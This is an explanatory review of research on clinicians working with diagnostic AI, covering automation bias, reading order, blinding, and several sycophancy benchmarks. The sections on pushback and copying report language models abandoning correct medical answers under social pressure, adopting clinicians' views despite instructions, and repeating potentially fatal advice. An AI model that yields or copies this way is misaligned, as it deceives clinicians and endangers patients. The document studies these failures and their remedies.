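Researchers often measure agreement on grades with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when readers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Ström, Kartasalo and colleagues (2020), *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and grading of prostate cancer in biopsies*, expert pathologists had average kappas of 0.60 to 0.73 with one another, and an AI scored 0.62. In Articulate Pro, the pathologists scored 0.63 among themselves in a test before the study. Their drafts agreed less with the AI, and kappa was 0.51 at one hospital and 0.38 at the other. The draft and the AI differed by more than one grade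 in 26 of 281 cancers.

Of the 21 reports that changed in Articulate Pro, 19 changed in grade. The published case list, unlike the totals, shows that the final grade matched the AI's in only nine of those 19. In two cases, the AI proposed a higher grade than the draft, but the grade after review was lower. In another, the AI had agreed with the draft and the grade still changed.

So the AI's main contribution to grading was to prompt a second human opinion. It is unclear whether it picked the right cases, because there was no comparison group in which colleagues reviewed randomly chosen cases. Pathologists whose agreement has a kappa of 0.63 would change some of each other's grades whichever cases they reviewed. The second pathologist could also see the draft and the AI's output, and either might have influenced them.

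These changes can affect a patient's treatment. A review raised the grade of one man's cancer from 2 to 3, which ruled out active surveillance, and surgeons removed his prostate. Another man's cancer went from grade 3 to grade 2, which made surveillance an option, though he chose hormones and radiotherapy. Browning and colleagues judged that five of the 21 changed reports could have affected treatment, including the two that changed the diagnosis.

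Pathologists changed grades more often in a Dutch study, *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), than in Articulate Pro. Three specialists graded biopsies from 130 patients alone and then again with Paige's software. They changed the grade in 30 of 182 biopsy entries with cancer (16.5%), including 11 changes between grades 1 and 2. They changed their view on whether cancer was present in only 4 of 283 entries. Some of the difference between the studies arises because the Dutch study counted entries instead of patients, and because the British protocol ignored differences between the top two grades. Some may also arise because the Dutch pathologists revised their own grades, whereas the British pathologists often asked someone else.

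The Dutch specialists became more confident in their grades, but the study doesn't show whether the new grades were better. Its reference standard was the same pathologist's grade without AI, so every change counted as a departure from it. If a man later has his prostate removed, pathologists can grade the whole tumour and check the biopsy grade against that. Browning and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biopsy grades matched these later grades more closely when pathologists had used this AI.

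Pathologists can find it hard to decide even whether a sample contains cancer. Articulate Pro's pathologists sometimes used a category for small areas that look suspicious but are not conclusive. The category has no clear criteria, and it accounted for nine of the 11 cases that the AI wrongly cleared in the locked-draft phase. Sandbank and colleagues cite a study in which breast pathologists' agreement fell as low as 48% for early, non-invasive abnormalities. An AI that disagrees with one pathologist in such cases may have reached a conclusion that another pathologist would share.

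### When pathologists follow wrong advice

In the main experiment on automation bias in pathology, 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were cancerous, rather than making a diagnosis (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*). Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may give a false negative.

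Participants judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a real AI, which was accurate on about half the images. In each round, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of DNA test.

In 38 of the 560 answers with AI (7%), a participant who had been right without it followed it to the wrong side of the cut-off. In 29, a participant followed it from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, following the AI across the cut-off did slightly more harm than good. But the average error across all estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

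Both results can be true because people tend to compromise. Suppose a pathologist estimates 30%, the AI says 10% and the truth is 26%. Meeting halfway gives 20%, which makes a usable sample appear unusable. In another case, the same habit would cancel out a large error. Rosbach and colleagues' later analysis of the experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate did.

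As in the CORA study, counting these cases as a share of all answers understates how often participants gave way when the AI was wrong. But these estimates are hard to make consistently, so some participants would have crossed the cut-off in the second round even without AI.

With the ten-second limit, participants moved closer to the AI's figure overall. They went from right to wrong 19 times in 280 answers both with and without the limit, but those wrong answers were off by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without it. A countdown on each image only crudely imitates a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

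There is less evidence on pathologists who reject correct advice. Rosbach and colleagues observed that participants mostly refused to cross the cut-off when the AI contradicted them, whether or not it was right, but did not publish how many of the refused recommendations were correct. Their 2026 analysis found that participants with more experience, and those more confident in their first estimates, relied less on the AI. Relying less on the AI would protect them when it is wrong, but could also lead them to reject correct advice.

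## Does the AI give way when a clinician pushes back?

Conversational models often drop correct medical answers when someone disagrees, even if the objection contains no new facts. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, some models gave up fewer than 1% of their correct answers and others gave up nearly all of them. Almost all of the objections in these tests were scripted, so there is no good estimate of how often working clinicians talk an AI out of a correct diagnosis.

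### Why a model drops a correct answer

Models give way partly because of how they are trained. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce more replies like the ones they preferred. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this training rewards agreement whether or not the user is right. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy to this kind of training, citing earlier research.

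A model may also treat the clinician's objection as evidence, since the objection is part of its input. Often it is good evidence, because the clinician may have examined the patient, seen an old scan or heard something that isn't in the notes.

Even an unexplained objection should lower the model's confidence if the person making it is usually right. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer, which means odds of 9 to 1 that it is correct. A clinician who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, then disagrees. That objection is four times as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right, so the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The model should still keep its answer. If the clinician were right 95% of the time, the chance that the model was correct would fall to 32%, and it should switch.

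Tang and Lin similarly argue that a model can reasonably change its answer in response to an expert label if the label carries information about how reliable the source is. Some yielding is therefore correct, so a count of changed answers cannot show whether a model yields too much.

### Tang and Lin's experiment

Tang and Lin counted both the correct answers that models gave up and the wrong ones they fixed. The disagreement in their experiment came from another AI assistant, not a clinician.

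The study used 1,989 yes-or-no questions, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Of these, 890 were about medical research abstracts, 299 about scientific claims and 800 about contracts. Even the medical questions were about research findings, not a patient's diagnosis.

Each model answered a question once, and the researchers reused that answer in three separate follow-ups:

- Neutral reflection: the user asks the model to reconsider, and nobody disagrees.
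- Anonymous disagreement: the user reports that another assistant gave the opposite answer.
- Expert-labelled disagreement: the user adds that the other assistant specialises in the field.

The five main models changed 3% to 8% of their correct answers after reflection alone, 8% to 22% after anonymous disagreement, and 10% to 23% after expert-labelled disagreement. The other assistant gave no reasons for disagreeing.

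The table shows the results for expert-labelled disagreement, with the five main models first and four newer ones below. Accuracy rises only if a model's selectivity exceeds its break-even value.

| Model | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Selectivity | Break-even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
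| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

All nine models changed wrong answers more readily than correct ones, but eight still lost accuracy because they lost more correct answers than they gained. Llama and Mistral often changed their answers but lost little accuracy, since they fixed more than 60% of their errors.

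The expert label accounted for only part of the drop in accuracy. Compared with anonymous disagreement, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points, made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's, and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.4 points.

The newer models answered 250 questions from a different set, with different prompts, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the first five. Only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to gain from changing its answers, and its net gain was one question, from four corrections and three mistakes. When the other assistant also gave a short argument for its answer, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.2 points.

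Adding an argument to the expert-labelled answer raised the share of changed answers by 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points across five older models. Among the four newer models, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. The prompts also differed in how much filler text they contained, so these figures are only a rough guide to the argument's effect.

On the medical questions alone, the combined accuracy of the five main models fell from 87.3% to 79.3% after disagreement labelled as coming from an expert. The published rates imply that the models abandoned about 18% of their correct answers and corrected about 58% of their wrong ones. The accuracy of the four newer models fell from 90.4% to 87.3%, as they abandoned 18 of 385 correct answers and corrected 5 of 41 wrong ones.

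These losses would probably be smaller with a competent clinician. The other assistant in the experiment contradicted every answer, while a clinician objects mainly when an answer seems wrong. A larger share of the contested answers would then be wrong, which lowers the break-even value. If half of them were wrong and GPT-5.6 Terra still changed 12.6% of its correct answers and 22.2% of its wrong ones, its accuracy on those questions would rise by about 5 points instead of falling by 8.8.

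### Who objects, and when

To find out which features of a conversation make models yield, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took 500 health questions from US government websites and paired each with a false claim that a physician had checked. They varied four things:

- whether the user claimed to be a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson
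- whether the user cited no source, one invented source or several
- whether the false claim came with the question or after the model had answered correctly
- whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer

Models endorsed the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question and in 7.0% when it challenged the model's correct answer. The second rate excludes questions the model first got wrong, so the two are not exactly comparable. SycEval, an earlier study by Fanous and colleagues using the same question collection, found that models yielded more often when the claim came with the question, so the effect of order may depend on the models and prompts.

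After answering correctly, the models yielded at rates ranging from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. GPT-OSS-120B also rated every response, including its own. Its ratings closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 480 trials, but this does not rule out some bias towards its own responses.

Models yielded most to users who claimed to be physicians (9.0%), followed by medical students (8.2%), nurses (5.8%) and laypeople (5.1%). Expertise alone evidently doesn't explain this order, since there is no clear reason to defer more to a medical student than to a nurse.

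Citing several invented sources raised the rate at which models gave way from 2.0% to 3.1% when the user's claim came with the question, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when the claim came after a correct answer. Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models and found that the models spent more of it checking the user's claim and sources when the claim came after their answer.

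The same two models gave way about 77% of the time in the few challenges where they spent more than 40% of their reasoning on their own earlier answer. This is only a correlation, and a model may re-examine its answer more when that answer was already shaky.

Putting the verified answer in the models' instructions reduced how often they gave way only from 7.8% of challenges to 6.3%. A hospital that connects its AI to a trusted reference source should therefore not assume that the AI will stick to it when a clinician disagrees.

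How often models endorsed false claims depended more on the topic than on the model. They did so in 16.6% of trials about how common a disease is or who is at risk, and in 5.5% of trials about symptoms and diagnosis. These were general questions of the kind patients ask, so the rate could be quite different for a disputed diagnosis in a particular patient.

### Three rounds of pressure

A clinician who disagrees may object more than once. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes MED-STRESS, a test with three rounds of objections. It put 800 questions from medical exams and research abstracts to nine models and measured how many of their initially correct answers they still gave after the third round.

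The researchers applied four kinds of pressure, each in a separate conversation. The user repeatedly expressed doubt, cited a senior doctor's contrary view, gave a plausible but false physiological argument, or warned that a different answer would be safer for the patient. None of this was valid new evidence. The last column of the table shows the results with an added standing instruction to put evidence above deference.

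| Model | Correct answers kept | Kept with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 93% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 7% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 8% |

When GPT-4o gave up correct answers under pressure, lack of knowledge was usually not the reason. Xiao and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly in an earlier check. GPT-4o still gave up 16% of its correct answers when the user repeatedly expressed doubt, 58% after safety warnings, 63% after false arguments and 96% when the user invoked a senior doctor.

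Neither larger size nor medical training reliably kept a model from giving way. The smaller Qwen model gave way less often than the larger one, and HuatuoGPT, a medical model, gave way almost completely. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better than DeepSeek-V3.2. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

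### Disputes about images

Models that read medical images also yield to claims that contradict the image. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 2,122 images from 18 clinical departments. Each multiple-choice question came with a wrong opinion from a supposed patient, medical student or physician. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the user's wrong answer 46% of the time, GPT-4.1 59%, and two of the four medical models more than 97%.

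Those rates overstate how often the models dropped correct answers, because they include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. GPT-4.1 answered 66% of the questions correctly when it wasn't given an opinion. Even if it gave the user's wrong answer on all of the other 34%, it must also have dropped correct answers on about 25% of all questions, which is at least 38% of those it got right alone. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a minimum of only 5%, so its true rate could be modest or high.

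Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are especially susceptible to apparent authority, but the results for leading models are mixed. GPT-4.1 followed an overconfident physician 50% of the time, a patient citing online information 63% of the time, and a medical student citing a senior figure 67% of the time.

A benchmark by Xu and colleagues, first posted in September 2025, tested 16 models under pressure that included corrections from experts and appeals to authority. On average, the models abandoned 55.2% of their correct answers. The average was 43.6% for commercial models, 53.3% for general open models and 70.5% for specialist medical models. The benchmark includes only questions on which pressure had already made some model change a correct answer, so these percentages don't represent everyday rates. The comparison between groups is more useful, but the medical models were also less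 accurate, so medical training may not be why they yielded more.

Xu and colleagues also measured attention weights, which describe how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Under pressure, the average weight on the social parts of the text rose from 0.045 to 0.076 and the weight on the image fell. They argue that asking a model to reason step by step helped so little because this shift had already distorted its view of the case.

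*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when a user backs up an objection with a document. Four small open models answered 400 yes-or-no questions about real CT, MRI and X-ray images. After a correct answer, a scripted user objected for up to ten rounds. In some conversations the user said that a radiologist colleague or another clinician agreed with the objection, and in half of them the user attached a fabricated prescription that stated the wrong answer.

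The models abandoned 80.1% of their 6,488 correct answers, usually at the first or second objection. The rate ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B, a medical model. But only about two-thirds of the first answers were correct, and guessing would get about half right, so many of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model loses little by giving up.

The document raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of yielding from 45.9% to 89.6% when the user claimed no authority, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 77.7% to 50.9% when the user cited a radiologist colleague. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the document prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to look at the image again. In separate conversations where this model's first answer was wrong and the user agreed with that answer, it switched to the correct answer 47% of the time without the document and 70% with it.

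In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the document and kept its own correct answer, but in 362 of these (40%) it later adopted the document's answer. The rate was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B. So when an AI sensibly objects to weak evidence, a clinician cannot assume that its conclusion will follow from that objection.

### Evidence from real clinicians

The best direct reports from clinicians come from *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), a study of AMIE, a Google language model for diagnosis. Twenty physicians worked through 302 difficult published cases, sometimes with AMIE's help. In interviews, several said their follow-up questions could lead AMIE to other diagnoses, and to conclusions they recognised as unsupported by the evidence.

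McDuff and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. The physicians asked AMIE an average of about three questions per case and were not given scripted objections. The published prompt template contains the case and the latest question but no earlier answers. The wording of a question alone may therefore have steered AMIE, without any argument over a previous diagnosis.

The study also shows why an AI should sometimes take a clinician's questions into account. The physicians could see scans and tables of laboratory results, while AMIE received only the main text of each case. A question based on a scan could therefore have given AMIE evidence it lacked.

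These physicians noticed when AMIE went wrong. A less confident doctor might mistake its new answer for independent support, when the AI had only adopted the doctor's own suggestion. That would be worse than having no second opinion, because the doctor would have less reason to check further.

Few studies measure both how often an AI accepts valid corrections and how often it gives way to wrong ones. Ping and colleagues had users make only false claims, and Ahmed and colleagues had users argue only for the wrong answer, so neither study could test whether the models would accept a valid correction. Tang and Lin counted both helpful and harmful changes, but an AI made the objections. A better study would let clinicians dispute real cases in their own words, then compare the AI's first and last answers with a reference standard.

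### Remedies and their cost

One remedy is to make the model check the evidence before it changes its answer. Tang and Lin told models to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change. With this instruction, three commercial models abandoned 76 correct answers instead of 171 when the other assistant gave only an answer. On the medical questions, they abandoned 45 instead of 89, while corrections barely changed, from 19 to 18.

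The check helped much less when the other assistant gave an argument. In a cleaner comparison without filler text, Claude Sonnet 4 still gave up 20.2% of its correct answers with the check, against 24.7% without it, and the four newer models showed no clear benefit. The check would also be harder to use in practice, because the excerpts were meant to contain everything the model needed and a patient's record is incomplete. A model that accepts only what is in the record would reject a clinician's report of a lump they had just felt but nobody had written down.

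Another approach filters out social pressure before the model answers. Xu and colleagues had models first summarize the image features, measurements and other objective facts, leaving out criticism and appeals to authority. The models then answered from that summary and cited the findings they had used. On average, they kept 40.6% of the correct answers they had previously abandoned under pressure, compared with 24.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o kept 69.4%.

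The filter worked worst against expert corrections and a type of pressure called mimicry, where it preserved about 20% and 18% of initially correct answers, respectively. Models sometimes altered or omitted findings in the summary to fit what the user had said. Because the measure covers only answers that were correct to begin with, it cannot show whether the filter discards useful objections. A clinician's message often mixes rank with fact, and a good filter would have to ignore the rank and keep the facts.

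The standing instruction used in MED-STRESS takes even fewer resources. With it, GPT-4o kept 93% of its correct answers, up from 42%, but the weakest models improved little. Xiao and colleagues therefore also retrained small models on conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept correct answers under pressure. After this retraining, called R-FT, Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.8% of its correct answers, up from 2%.

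R-FT also had a drawback. When the researchers gave R-FT-trained models valid evidence that their first answer was wrong, the models accepted only 59.7% of the corrections. Models trained with two earlier methods, PBT (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues) and DuET-PD (Tan and colleagues), were easier to correct but also easier to mislead.

The best method depends on how often the person objecting is right. The last two columns of the table show estimates of how often the model would end up with the correct answer if 20% or 80% of objections were valid. These estimates combine the correction rates with the rates at which Llama 3.1 8B kept correct answers in the main test.

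| Training method | Correct answers kept | Valid corrections accepted | Correct at the end, 20% of objections valid | Correct at the end, 80% valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-FT | 99.8% | 59.7% | 92% | 68% |
| PBT | 61.4% | 78.4% | 65% | 75% |
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% | 29% | 81% |

On these figures, the firmest model does best until about two-thirds of objections are valid. Studies of real disagreements have found rates both above and below that threshold. In the CORA study of dermatology questions, only one of the physician and the AI was right in 219 decisions, and it was the physician in 48 of them (22%). In the study of children with brittle bones, radiologists were right in 88% of the cases where most of them disagreed with the AI. If a developer trains a model to hold firm without knowing how often clinicians' objections will be valid, the model may keep its correct answers in some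 hospitals but persist in its mistakes in others.

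## Who should read first, and should each see the other's opinion?

A clinician and an AI give each other the most information if each records an answer before seeing the other's. There is a strong case for having the AI do this, because language models tend to repeat what clinicians tell them and getting an answer beforehand takes only one extra request. The case is less clear for clinicians. Committing first preserves their independent opinion, but in one experiment clinicians who did so then largely ignored the AI.

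### What an independent opinion adds

In the earlier example, 7 in every 1,000 women have cancer and both readers have 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. An independent second reader is 17 times as likely to flag a woman with cancer as a woman without it (85% against 5%). If both readers flag a woman, her chance of cancer is 67%.

Now suppose the second reader can see the first reader's flags and copies one in six of them. The second reader then repeats 87.5% of the correct flags and 21% of the false ones, so a second flag is only about four times as likely when the patient has cancer as when they don't. When both readers flag a case, the chance of cancer drops to 33%. Copying also hides disagreements that would otherwise go to arbitration. An independent second reader would contest 95% of the first reader's false flags, but this reader would contest only 79%.

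Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English breast screening centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, a blinded second reader agreed 69.8% of the time and an unblinded one 74.7%, so seeing the decision removed about a sixth of the disagreements. Seeing an all-clear had no such effect, as the second reader recalled 2.3% of those women either way.

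After arbitration, services recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader was not. The positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without, and cancer detection was about the same. Blinding may not explain all of the difference, because first readers, who had nobody to copy, also recalled fewer women in the blinded group. But the six centres that used both methods showed a similar difference in recalls.

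The effect of blinding depends on what a service does with disagreements. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. The recall rate was higher with blinding (3.3% against 2.9%), and so was sensitivity (83.1% against 75.5%). Blinding reveals more disagreements, and English arbitrators, unlike the Dutch programme, could dismiss the weak ones.

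A blinded second reader finds cancers that the first one misses, but also raises more false alarms. Across 99,013 examinations in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, second readers found 82 cancers beyond the 616 found through single reading and raised 530 more false alarms.

### Four reading orders

With an AI as one of the readers, there are four main arrangements:

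| Order | What the clinician has seen before first answering | What the AI has seen before answering |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Patient's data and the AI's answer | Patient's data |
| Simultaneous | Patient's data and the AI's answer, shown together | Patient's data |
| Clinician first | Patient's data | Patient's data and, with a conversational model, often the clinician's answer |
| Fully blinded | Patient's data | Patient's data |

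In fully blinded reading, a rule or a third person combines the two answers. A fixed-output system is always independent of the clinician because the clinician's decision is not part of its input, so the only question is when to show its result.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the AI's results and could change their minds. A finding counted as present if at least half of an earlier group of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

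The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and the screen showed a red triangle for scores of 60% or more. Findings just below and just above 60% should be about equally convincing on the image, so a sharp jump in the share reported suggests that the triangle swayed the radiologists. Those who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it, while those who answered first reported 25% and 40%.

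Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results seemed to be misled less by its mistakes, but also helped less when it was right. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its results immediately. When the AI was right, they were 94% accurate, compared with 96% for the other group. Over all findings, the two groups were almost equal, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone scored 94%. With so few radiologists, these small differences could be due to chance.

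The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They rated the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. Committing to an answer may have made them feel that the case was settled. They did not take noticeably longer, though they felt that the AI slowed them down.

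Showing radiologists the AI's output while they read does not necessarily make them more consistent. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists agreed with their own repeat readings about as well with AI (kappa 0.58) as without it (0.57).

### A trial of AI first and AI second

The best evidence on reading order for written cases is a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with detailed instructions.

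In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and saw its analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. After reading its reply, they had to revise or keep each answer. Two physicians who did not know which group each response came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

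The average score was 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI alone scored 87%. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's initial answers, so no separate group worked without AI throughout.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. The AI-first group scored significantly better, by 8.9%, on clinically actionable decisions (the final diagnosis and next steps). But this AI diagnosed much better than the unaided physicians, so any order that moved them closer to its answers would probably have raised their scores. The same influence could lower their scores if the AI were weaker.

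In the AI-second group, scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8%), all but one by a single point. Such changes can't be counted in the AI-first group because its physicians recorded no answer before seeing the AI's list. Some of them may have dropped a correct idea after reading it, and the trial would not have shown this. Asking clinicians to commit first therefore not only keeps their opinions independent but also lets a service measure how often the AI makes their decisions worse.

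The trial also included a synthesis step, in which the AI made a table of the candidate diagnoses after both sides had given their views. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, with a short critique of the evidence for and against. The physician could then question the AI or argue with it. The AI-second group received the table straight after the AI's analysis, while the AI-first group could ask for it.

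Everett and colleagues credit this collaborative design for much of the improvement, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant benefit. The comparison is loose because only 8% of physicians in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one, and no group used the customised AI without the synthesis. The AI also failed to produce the table in 10% of AI-second cases.

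### When the AI copies the clinician

In the study described in the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers told the AI to analyse each case by itself "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input information". After reading the transcripts, they suspected that it had not done so. They took 29 cases from each group, matched by patient, and checked whether the AI's "independent" answers contained what physicians in the AI-second group had first written.

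| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| AI's list contained all of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The AI-first figures show how much overlap to expect when the AI has not seen the physician's answers. Most of the extra overlap in the AI-second group was therefore probably copying. Telling the model to disregard the physician's answers does not remove them from its input, so they can still influence everything it writes.

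This undermines the synthesis. If the table attributes a diagnosis to both the physician and the AI, the physician will reasonably treat it as confirmed, even though the AI may only have repeated the physician's opinion. This is the same problem as a second flag copied from the first, but it is harder to spot because the AI presents the diagnosis as its own analysis.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested whether models copy a clinician's harmful ideas as well as good ones. They used 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each configuration answered every case 20 times from the case alone, 20 times with a good opinion from a clinician, and 20 times with a poor one. The good opinion listed the correct diagnosis among others. The poor one left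 it out and recommended next steps that could delay the diagnosis or hurt the patient. The models were again instructed not to mimic the clinician.

With the good opinion, the models listed the correct diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain surely came from copying the clinician's diagnosis, which gives the clinician no new information. With the poor opinion, the models listed the correct diagnosis an average of 5.4 points less often, even though the clinician had only omitted it and not argued against it. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

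The models also repeated dangerous advice. Of the bad recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 attempts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies for when the AI has to see the clinician's opinion. The first is to tell the AI that the clinician is not confident in it. GPT-5 without extended reasoning listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of attempts from the case alone, but in only 65.1% when it also saw the poor opinion. Adding the statement about confidence closed that gap and kept the benefit of good opinions. The second is to run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. With this filter, models repeated 5.3% of potentially fatal recommendations instead of 32.1%, but the filter also removed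 about a fifth of the helpful ones.

### Storing the AI's answer before it sees the clinician's

A service does not have to choose between an independent AI and an independent clinician, because the AI can answer first without anyone reading its answer first. The sequence could be:

1. The software sends the AI the patient's data without the clinician's opinion, and stores the AI's answer unseen.
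2. The clinician records a provisional answer.
3. The software shows the AI's stored answer. In a separate request, it asks the AI to compare the two answers and criticise both.
4. The clinician makes the final decision, and both original answers stay as they were.

The AI's stored answer is a record of its original conclusion, even if the AI shifts towards the clinician's view during the comparison or a later argument. Lopez and colleagues likewise recommend first getting an independent answer from models that readily conform.

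The AI should still receive the clinician's examination findings, and only the clinician's interpretation needs to be withheld at first. Researchers can do this easily in an experiment by editing the case, but real referral letters and notes are full of earlier doctors' suspicions. A service could therefore withhold the current clinician's opinion from the AI more easily than earlier doctors' opinions.

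Step 2 is more debatable, since it could lead clinicians to dismiss the AI, as the veterinary radiologists did. The physicians in the Everett trial were more willing to reconsider. Fourteen of the 43 in the AI-second group asked the AI no further questions, but all 14 still changed something in their answers. This is probably partly because they had to explicitly revise or confirm their answers. They also received a written critique, whereas the radiologists saw only scores and triangles. If a service asks clinicians to commit first, it should probably also require them to make a deliberate second decision.

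### Does it help to know that the first reader was an AI?

The Strasbourg experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, one of whom works for the AI's maker, tested the effect of hiding the first reader's identity, not their opinion. Second readers always saw the first reader's marks on the mammogram but did not always know who had made them.

The sample was 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers, and each assessed every woman's mammograms once. This produced 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately. The study randomised whether the first reader was the AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. All marks appeared as the same kind of box, and the second reader's decision was final.

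Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they did not. These percentages match 84 and 60 out of 440, so they are evidently shares of all the women's examinations rather than of the errors available to correct. The second readers had a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and usual mistakes, so they could watch for those mistakes when they knew that a box came from the AI. But the published comparison combines AI and human first readers, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from closer scrutiny of the AI.

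Second readers also corrected the AI's errors more readily than those of human first readers, but the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first because it made far more errors.

| First reader | Accuracy of first reading | Accuracy of final decision | Net errors removed per 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% | 0.5 |
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% | 6.8 |

The AI and the radiologists had nearly the same sensitivity, because the researchers had set the AI's operating point to match. But the AI wrongly flagged 28.5% of breasts without cancer, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. Second readers removed many of these false alarms, but not enough to make up the whole difference. They cleared 63% of the AI's false marks on large calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

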